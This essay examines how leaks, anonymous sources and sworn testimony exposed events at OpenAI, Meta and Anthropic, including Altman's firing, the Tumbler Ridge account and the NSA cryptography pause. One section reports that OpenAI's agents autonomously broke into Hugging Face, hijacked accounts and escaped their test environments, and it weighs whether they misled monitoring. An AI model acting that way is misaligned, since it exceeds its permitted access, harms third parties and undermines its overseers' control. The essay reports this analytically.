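A better point in Meta's favour is the rulebook's caveat, quoted in eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The standards therefore set the limit of what trainers should let through and did not describe what Meta wanted. Gizmodo's headline, *Meta Told AI to Go Ahead and Be ‘Sensual’ With Kids*, presents this permission as an instruction. The rulebook also cannot show how often Meta's chatbots gave such replies to real children, which would take chat logs or a test.

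But permitting troubling material is itself a problem when the company generates it. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, distinguished between a platform that lets a user post such material and one that generates it. She was puzzled that Meta had accepted some of these examples.

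Someone at Meta may well have objected to the passage on children, but the public has no sign of it because a finished policy doesn't include the debate that led to it. An unnamed employee could have revealed who wanted the passage and whether anyone opposed it.

The leak gave outsiders a much more precise account of a chatbot's limits than companies usually publish. Willison (2025) found the contents grim, but thought such documents were among the best available descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished AI companies would release more of them.

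### The papers behind the New Yorker's portrait of Altman

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based their April 2026 article about Altman on interviews and hundreds of pages of internal papers. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had worked on it for more than a year and spoken to over a hundred people close to him. David Remnick, the magazine's editor, said they had talked to Altman six times. Farrow said it was more than a dozen, counting the final fact-check.

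They had two main sets of papers. Ilya Sutskever compiled the first, about seventy pages that included internal Slack messages, to persuade his fellow directors that Altman and Brockman should not run OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that he sent the pages as disappearing messages because he feared Altman. One memo opens with a list of things that Altman does in "a consistent pattern", and Tech Brew reports that the first item is "Lying". The second set is more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while he led safety work at OpenAI, in which he wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

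Farrow and Marantz wrote that "neither collection of documents contains a smoking gun", though people in Silicon Valley had wondered for years what Sutskever knew and many expected one damning secret. The documents describe many smaller episodes, such as Altman offering two people the same job or misleading colleagues about safety requirements, any one of which might be a misunderstanding.

A pattern of incidents can be sound evidence that someone misleads colleagues, because thirty incidents are unlikely to all be misunderstandings. But the incidents must be reasonably independent, and the person collecting them must not have left out the occasions when Altman was straightforward. Sutskever was assembling a case for dismissal, so he had no reason to include those. The interviews help, since Farrow said that a majority of the people interviewed had found they could not rely on what Altman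 told them. However, many of these people knew one another and had discussed him for years.

Both men now run companies that compete with OpenAI, Amodei as chief executive of Anthropic. Commercial rivalry cannot explain what is in Amodei's notes, because he wrote them before Anthropic existed. It could explain why somebody let reporters see them. However, Amodei was already in conflict with Altman when he wrote some of the notes.

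The quality of the evidence varies by episode. One concerns OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to stop competing with a rival that was close to safely building human-level AI and to help it instead. This was Amodei's most important safety demand during the negotiations for Microsoft's 2019 investment. In the article, Amodei finds that a late addition would let Microsoft block any such merger, and Altman denies that the provision exists. Amodei reads it aloud and eventually makes a colleague confirm to Altman that it is there. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this. The contract could prove that Microsoft had a veto, but readers depend on the memories of the people involved for the account of the argument.

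In another episode, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup and cited a senior executive, who denied saying any such thing. Altman then supposedly denied making the accusation. This most damaging detail comes from "one person briefed on the exchange", which suggests the person was not in the room. Altman said that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

Documents can also contradict each other. When OpenAI created its for-profit company, Holden Karnofsky, a director, objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the official minutes list him as abstaining. Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI recorded the abstention apparently without his consent, after a lawyer warned that a dissenting vote might invite further investigation. OpenAI gave them the minutes and said that several employees remembered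 him abstaining. The minutes would normally be better evidence than the notes, but they can't settle an accusation that someone falsified them.

The best-supported episode is a private pact that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed. Altman had agreed to resign as chief executive if both of the others asked him to, and the board did not know. Altman disputed the description of the pact as a deal for the top job, and Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic".

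In another case, readers have no report to compare with two conflicting statements. After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI commissioned an outside inquiry into the events around his dismissal, and it produced nothing in writing. Altman said he believed that every director who joined afterwards had received the oral briefings. A person "with direct knowledge" called this "an absolute, outright lie".

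Altman's rivals were circulating dossiers of allegations about his private life, and some of the dossiers came from intermediaries for Elon Musk. Farrow and Marantz spent months checking the allegations, found no evidence for the most serious ones, and said so in their article. Their willingness to report a finding in Altman's favor makes their other conclusions more credible.

Altman mostly replied that he did not remember an event, or accepted that something had happened but disputed the description. Such replies are hard to disprove, but an honest man might also give them about conversations several years old. When the reporters asked whether running an AI company called for unusual integrity, he first said that many businesses could have a huge impact on society. He later sent a statement that began "Yes, it demands a heightened level of integrity". Farrow thought Altman was confronting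 the criticism more sincerely than before, and Altman talked to him about being a people pleaser. A month later Altman defended his honesty in court, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

Mowshowitz, who has long criticised Altman, thought the article mostly fair but felt that some of it made ordinary conduct look suspicious. Although the article draws on hundreds of pages of documents, its figure for the superalignment team's compute comes from unnamed people, so readers have to check how each claim is attributed.

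### How the companies responded

OpenAI acknowledged the equity provision one day after Piper's first story and began releasing former employees six days after it. Fortune's story about the superalignment team's missing compute appeared the same week, based on six unnamed sources and no published document. OpenAI did not answer it directly for about ten weeks, and did so only after senators asked. Mowshowitz pointed out in May that the company had not admitted or explained breaking its compute promise. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and mostly defended the shorter schedule for o3. It announced no specific correction on compute, GPT-4o or o3, although after GPT-4o it promised more time for testing.

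Part of the difference is that a company has little room to evade questions about a written clause. Piper could ask OpenAI whether it had written the words and still used them. Kahn could ask how much compute the team had received, but only OpenAI had the figures, so it could decline to answer and no one could prove it wrong.

The documents may not be the only reason OpenAI and Meta withdrew their rules, however. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the savings of its current staff, and Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company after the first story, so managers had to calm people they needed to keep. Meta faced angry senators and a story about children. The New Yorker's reporters had hundreds of pages, but the replies they got were mainly that people didn't remember, probably because the documents concerned a man's past conduct and contained no rule that OpenAI could withdraw.

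Cost also matters. OpenAI could spend almost nothing to delete a clause that it said it had never enforced, but Farrow and Marantz estimated that the computing power OpenAI had promised was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

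## Reports of incidents that companies had not announced

An incident is harder for a company to hide than a compute budget, because outsiders such as a hacker, the police or another business may also know about it. A reporter can also ask a yes-or-no question about whether it happened. One such incident, Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India, later came up in sworn testimony.

### The hacker in OpenAI's messaging system

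On 4 July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 (the text appears in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, 2024). The hacker copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI. The Times attributed this to two people familiar with the incident, who wanted anonymity because they were discussing sensitive company information.

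OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to a fuller copy of the story, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security.

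Two sources are enough to establish that the meeting took place, since anyone who attended could describe it first-hand. They are weaker evidence of how far the hacker got. Unless the sources worked on the investigation, they probably learned this from the executives at the meeting, so the reassuring part of the story may be the company's own account, repeated second-hand. The belief that the hacker acted alone has even less support, because OpenAI had not called the FBI, which would have been better placed than the company to test it.

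The news divided the staff. Some feared that China or another adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger American security, and they questioned how seriously the company took the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on making future AI safe, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated.

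Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. In the comments the Times printed, she did not dispute the hack or the decision to keep it quiet. Aschenbrenner had also alluded to the breach on a podcast, under his own name, before the story came out. His remarks and the lack of a denial from OpenAI leave little reason to doubt that the hack happened.

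It is less clear that OpenAI should have announced the breach. The Times wrote that there was little evidence that the AI of 2024 posed a significant national security risk. It quoted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, saying that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm. But Aschenbrenner was worried about later, more capable models, and a company that one individual can break into has reason to doubt that it could keep out a state. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The story does not seem slanted by this, since it includes the executives' reasons and several points in OpenAI's favour.

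### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that in June 2025 OpenAI employees had discussed the ChatGPT account of the suspect, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, and had considered going to the police.

The Journal relied on "people familiar with the matter", according to Fox News. These people said that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that an automated system had flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees then discussed whether to alert the Canadian authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

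OpenAI soon confirmed most of this. It told a Canadian technology publication that it had banned the account for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. A spokesperson said the conversations had not met OpenAI's threshold for a referral, which The Decoder quotes as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

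Only the account of the staff debate came from unnamed people, and later reports differ on how it ended. The Decoder and heise online's *Rampage in Canada* both say that management decided against calling the police. Fortune (2026) says the dozen employees "ultimately decided not to". TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) also says that the staff debated calling and did not, and it doesn't mention managers. This was a safety dispute like the ones over GPT-4o and o1 if managers overruled people who wanted to call, but a group judgement that turned out terribly if the staff agreed not to. OpenAI's statement about the threshold is consistent with both versions.

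OpenAI may have applied its own rule correctly, since the rule requires danger to be "imminent" and the shooting came eight months after the conversations. The better criticism is that the rule's threshold was too high for accounts like this one. An automated system had flagged the account, employees had reviewed it, and the company had judged it bad enough to ban. Lowering the threshold for such accounts would sacrifice far less privacy than lowering it for everyone. If a company referred every violent conversation, the police would get reports on a huge number of novelists, gamers and people in distress. If, to invent a figure, one in 10,000 users who write such things went on to attack someone, the police would get reports on 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one, and all of them would lose some privacy.

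After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to support the investigation. In an April letter to the community, quoted by Fortune, Altman wrote that "an apology is necessary to recognize the harm". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, agreed that the apology was necessary but called it "grossly insufficient" for what the families had suffered. Local leaders have claimed that OpenAI could have done more to prevent the shooting.

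The first lawsuits over the shooting also came in April. OpenAI responded that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools to assist violence. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In a blog post at the time, the company wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The threshold its spokesperson gave in February had specified "serious physical" harm, so the new wording would cover lesser harms, though it may only be a looser summary of the same rule. Both versions require the risk to be imminent, which was probably the hardest requirement for Van Rootselaar's conversations to meet.

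More lawsuits in September accused OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said he thought about the victims and their families every day. Whether the accusation is true depends on who made the decision in June 2025 and why. The employees' messages from those days would probably show both, and a court can order the company to produce them.

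### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident became public mainly through named organisations. OpenAI had acknowledged it by 22 July, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). The company said it had been evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

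OpenAI had much less choice about disclosure than in 2023, because the victim this time was another company, which could have announced the break-in itself. The 2023 break-in was at OpenAI, and perhaps only the hacker and OpenAI's own staff and directors knew about it.

The acknowledgement was fairly quick but incomplete. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs, weeks before the break-in, that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI also wrote that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

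Three weeks later, in a story carried by CNA as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), Reuters reported that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May, nearly two months before the main breach. Its sources were researchers who had reviewed the activity. This is better evidence than an employee's memory, because another specialist with access to the same traces could repeat the analysis. But an insider could describe what people at OpenAI made of the early signs and whether anyone asked to stop the tests, which the analysis cannot show.

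### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026, reporters relied much more on unnamed people for a story about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages secret. On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography (*OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*). According to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026), The Information had reviewed an internal message in which Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI declined to comment.

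On 3 December The New York Times gave a reason. People familiar with the matter said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping and code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. They said it wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that this claim then rested on unnamed sources in one outlet, and that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

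In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, which they did not consider an immediate threat to the public. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This appears to be a mild objection to the request that the Times had reported.

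The statement also confirmed part of an earlier Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. The newspaper had reported that unpublished findings by the two companies, rather than papers Anthropic had just released, had prompted the NSA's public warning of 2 December. The companies wrote that the government had been referring to their discoveries, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers. Two people had also told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking. The companies named no algorithms, so those two people are the only source for this claim. Their account was still useful in a week when rumours of a broken cipher were spreading and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

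Two more reports appeared on 6 December. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer, and that the administration had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause. It was unclear whether all three had. VandeHei cited no sources for this, named or unnamed. He said only that he had spent the week between Washington and San Francisco and "picked up some very illuminating insight", so readers cannot tell how many people he spoke to.

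Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter in a report that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Both said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. Only one said that Anthropic had stopped in October. The NSA was also considering whether to require people in the industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters said it could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

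Wheatley (2026) retold the Reuters report less carefully in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. He turned Reuters' "potential rules" into something the NSA "intends to require". He also dated the order to halt to the previous week, although he wrote in the same paragraph that Anthropic stopped in October. He also relayed a single source's statement to Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated by the pause. The worry was that Chinese laboratories could use the time to catch up.

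Altman came closest to confirming the request on the record. In a podcast broadcast that Sunday and quoted by The Jerusalem Post, he said the government was right to decide for itself how such work was done and who saw the results. Two days later, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency did not say whether it had made the request, as DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. Its statement sounds like a denial, but an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow field and still believe that it was not slowing technology down.

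The NSA very probably made the request. Three newsrooms reported it, The Information had seen a written instruction at OpenAI, Altman spoke as if the government were in charge of the matter, and nobody denied it outright. But the newsrooms may have shared sources, and the dates are less certain than the request itself.

The companies had a better reason for secrecy here than OpenAI had in 2023 or 2025. People who find a flaw in a cipher normally tell those who can repair it before telling everyone else. A foreign government could also infer that the research was worth trying just from learning that American companies had paused it.

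### What a company would now have to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, whose whistleblower rules followed the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, has also required developers to report "critical safety incidents". A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

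The definition is narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but the threshold is again more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

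| Event | First public account | Delay | Report due under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack of OpenAI's messages, early 2023 | The New York Times, July 2024 | About 15 months after staff learned of it | No |
| Decision not to call police, June 2025 | The Wall Street Journal, February 2026 | About 8 months | Almost certainly not |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, by 22 July | Three weeks at most | Arguable |
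| Earlier probing of Hugging Face, May 2026 | Reuters, 16 September | About 4 months | Arguable |
| OpenAI's halt to cryptography work, mid-November 2026 | The Information, 30 November | About 2 weeks | No |
| Anthropic's pause, October 2026 | The New York Times, 3 December | 1 to 2 months | No |

The 2023 hacker did not reach any model weights, and even stealing a copy of OpenAI's best model would not have triggered the duty unless somebody was hurt. Other laws might not have required disclosure either. State data-breach laws generally protect personal information, not trade secrets, which may be why the executives stressed that customers' data was safe. Publicly traded companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, but OpenAI was not publicly traded at the time.

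Tumbler Ridge falls outside the definition because eight deaths are far below the catastrophic threshold and OpenAI had not lost control of its model. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in June 2025 either, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and a conversation with a dangerous user is not one.

The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but apparently no one was injured, so the case would depend on whether the agents deceived the company. The agents escaped their test environments. If they misled OpenAI's monitoring to do so, its lawyers could still dispute whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. They could also note that the company was running an evaluation at the time, though an evaluation of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive its own developer.

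The cryptography findings concerned what models can do, and no one had used them to cause harm. The companies say they reported the findings to the federal government anyway.

A report under SB 53 might not have informed the public about any of these events. The law exempts the reports from California's public-records rules, and the state is to publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

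## What sworn testimony showed about earlier anonymous reports

Much of the explanation for why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 came out in a lawsuit. No incident-reporting law would have made the company explain the decision. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned the charity he funded to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, and jurors heard testimony from many of the people whose quarrels unnamed sources had described to reporters in 2023.

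### The first reports

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying little more than that he had not been candid with it. By the next day, Fortune (2023) was compiling other outlets' reports. Forbes cited several unnamed sources who said investors planned to threaten lawsuits, and The New York Times cited three who said Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company. Such sources could describe what people were doing that weekend, but few can have known why the four directors had acted, since the directors had explained themselves to almost nobody.

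Fortune (2023) described a popular theory that tied Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to a wider split between "accelerationists", who want to build AI quickly, and "doomers", who fear it could be catastrophic. Two insiders contradicted this under their own names. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or anything to do with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as interim chief executive, also said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Both men were presumably relying on what the directors had told them.

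The smaller details in press reports have held up fairly well. Ilya Sutskever gave sworn testimony in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, and a user of the LessWrong forum posted parts of it as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Some of his answers bear directly on statements that reporters had attributed to unnamed people.

| Press report | Sourcing | Sutskever under oath |
|---|---|---|
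| OpenAI's leaders discussed removing Helen Toner from the board | "A person involved in the conversations" (The New York Times, 2023) | He discussed it with Altman and at one point supported it |
| Sutskever sided with the directors who wanted Altman out | Two people familiar with the board's deliberations (The New York Times, 2023) | He thought the appropriate action was "Termination" |
| He had been waiting until the make-up of the board allowed it | Insiders' accounts (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) | Correct |
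| He had expected employees to cheer | Insiders' accounts (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) | He had not expected strong feelings either way |

The single source for the talks about Toner was evidently right. Keach Hagey, the Journal's reporter, described Sutskever's plans more accurately than his expectations. Sutskever said he had not spoken to her for the article, so she must have learned about his expectations from someone else, and people can usually report a colleague's actions more accurately than his thoughts.

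Sutskever also gave a slightly different reason for sending his memo on Altman, which the New Yorker later used, in disappearing messages. Zvi Mowshowitz had written that Sutskever did this because he feared Altman. Under oath, Sutskever said he was worried about a leak. He did cite Altman when explaining why he hadn't sent him a copy, saying that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions.

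Sutskever's testimony closely matches another report from 2023, which cited people familiar with the matter. They said he was upset when Altman promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, and saw this as part of a habit of setting staff against one another. In the deposition, Sutskever confirmed that his memo described Altman as pitting Pachocki against him. He said Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run.

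### GPT-4 in India

In November 2022, about four months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about disturbing replies from an AI chatbot called Sydney, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post the following February and could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to its new Bing search engine. The company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Even if true, that doesn't establish which model was answering users two years later.

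Windows Central, retelling a report based on insiders, wrote that Microsoft had released a test in India of an unfinished product, which the insiders said was GPT-4, and that Altman had attended a board meeting without mentioning the test. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a fuller account in the New Yorker in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI meant to review models before release. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about the test informally. The account also named Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied the story, then confirmed it.

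The following month Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model itself presented a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

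The early release is now about as certain as anything in this history. Campbell's sworn testimony supports it, but Microsoft's confirmation is better evidence because a company has no reason to invent its own lapse. Her statement about the risk also narrows the insiders' charge to a skipped check on a model that turned out to be fairly harmless, much like employees' later complaints about GPT-4o's hurried tests. But Campbell was speaking with hindsight. In November 2022, the people responsible for evaluating the model had not finished, so they lacked the basis for her later confidence.

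Campbell's testimony does not settle whether Altman hid the release from his directors. A related accusation is also hard to settle. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, describes Altman telling the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The committee's records could show how many it approved, but what Altman told the directors is harder to establish unless somebody took notes.

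### Safety and candour

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified only in a recorded video, which Musk's lawyers played on 6 May. She said Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else "completely the opposite". She also said he was "creating chaos", set executives against one another and undermined her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Still, she had wanted him to stay. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

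One of Murati's examples did concern safety. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* reports that she said "No" when asked whether that was true. She had checked with Jason Kwon, now the chief strategy officer, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that she called this a "misalignment" between the two men.

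Murati knows first-hand what each man told her. The claim that Altman lied is an inference from the conflict between their accounts. It is a reasonable inference because Kwon should have known the legal advice, but lawyers' advice can be conditional, and an impatient executive may hear "probably not" as "no". An email from the legal department would be stronger evidence than either recollection.

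The model was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo had a section on this episode, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He didn't know, and he had never spoken to Kwon about it. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said that at the time he thought he knew, but that he "knew it through secondhand knowledge."

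Eddy's further questions about the memo were probably the most useful part of the record for anyone interested in sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, as had a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor where Altman previously worked, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Lightcap, and Sutskever had not checked it with Lightcap. Murati was also the source of a claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, which Sutskever had not checked with Brockman. Asked why not, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

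The story about Y Combinator passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before the directors read it. Toner repeated a version on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Y Combinator had fired Altman in 2019, Quartz reported. The Washington Post had published the same claim soon after OpenAI's board dismissed him, so the claim does not depend on that chain alone. But a reporter who interviewed Murati, Sutskever and a director about it in 2023 could have cited "three people familiar with the matter" even though all three accounts came from Lightcap.

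Sutskever stood by his judgement at the trial on 11 May. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the deposition, he had said he wrote the memo because the independent directors asked him to, most likely through Adam D'Angelo, who wanted screenshots. Both accounts can be true if he began collecting examples before anyone asked for them.

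Toner gave a similar explanation in her video testimony. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that she cited no single cause but described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Robertson and Lopatto reported that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and noted that she had told much the same story on a podcast in 2024. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without any communication with it. The directors experienced these events themselves and did not learn of them from Murati's screenshots.

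McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns" and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She connected these doubts with safety more clearly than any other witness. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". In other words, if the directors could not rely on the chief executive's reports about current models, they could hardly supervise more dangerous ones. In a 2024 article in The Economist, she and Toner had argued more broadly that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

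Lightcap's memo and the theory about doomers were therefore both partly right. The directors dismissed Altman because they had stopped believing him, including about safety reviews, and not because they thought a particular model was dangerous or wanted slower progress than he did. The memo behind the dismissal had a section on the Deployment Safety Board, which a reader in November 2023 would not have guessed from the denial alone that "safety practices" were involved.

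Altman denied the accusation, citing "misunderstandings" and saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to KION. OpenAI's new board had already rejected Toner's and McCauley's allegations in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. In testimony reported by Quartz (2026), Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and complained that the directors had given him almost no reasons. Two people who were not his allies in the dispute gave that complaint some support. Murati had also wanted a better explanation, and Sutskever conceded in his deposition that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

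### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, as Altman was returning to OpenAI, Reuters published a more dramatic explanation for his firing. Two people familiar with the matter said that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), which could solve math problems at about grade-school level. The sources in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances and did not specify the dangers the researchers had raised.

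Reuters acknowledged that its reporters had not been able to review the letter or verify what Q* could do, and that the staff who wrote the letter did not respond to them. The reporters apparently knew who at least some of those staff were, which counts a little in the story's favour. The Information also reported on the letter, but it had not seen a copy either, according to The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter*.

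The Verge soon contradicted the story. A person familiar with the matter told it that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal (The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023)). Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* compared the two reports and noted that the first had two sources and The Verge's had one. It also pointed out that a reader could accept either report without believing OpenAI had made a breakthrough.

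Counting sources does not help much here. A director would know whether the board had received a letter, while a researcher would know only that somebody had sent one, and neither outlet revealed which kind of person it had spoken to. Both reports could be right if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. The Peak obscured this possibility by reporting that The Verge's source denied the letter existed.

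OpenAI's apparent confirmation of the story may have been circular. The Verge quoted Reuters as reporting that Murati had told employees a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". In the milder version that Pakistan's Express Tribune carried on 24 November, one of the sources said that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and a letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, said Murati had told employees what the media reports were about without commenting on their accuracy. If so, Reuters had asked OpenAI about a letter, Murati had warned staff that a story about a letter was coming, and a source had then cited her warning as evidence that the letter existed.

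OpenAI also said at the time that the researchers' concerns had not prompted the board to act. People familiar with Q* confirmed that the project was real but doubted that it was such a breakthrough.

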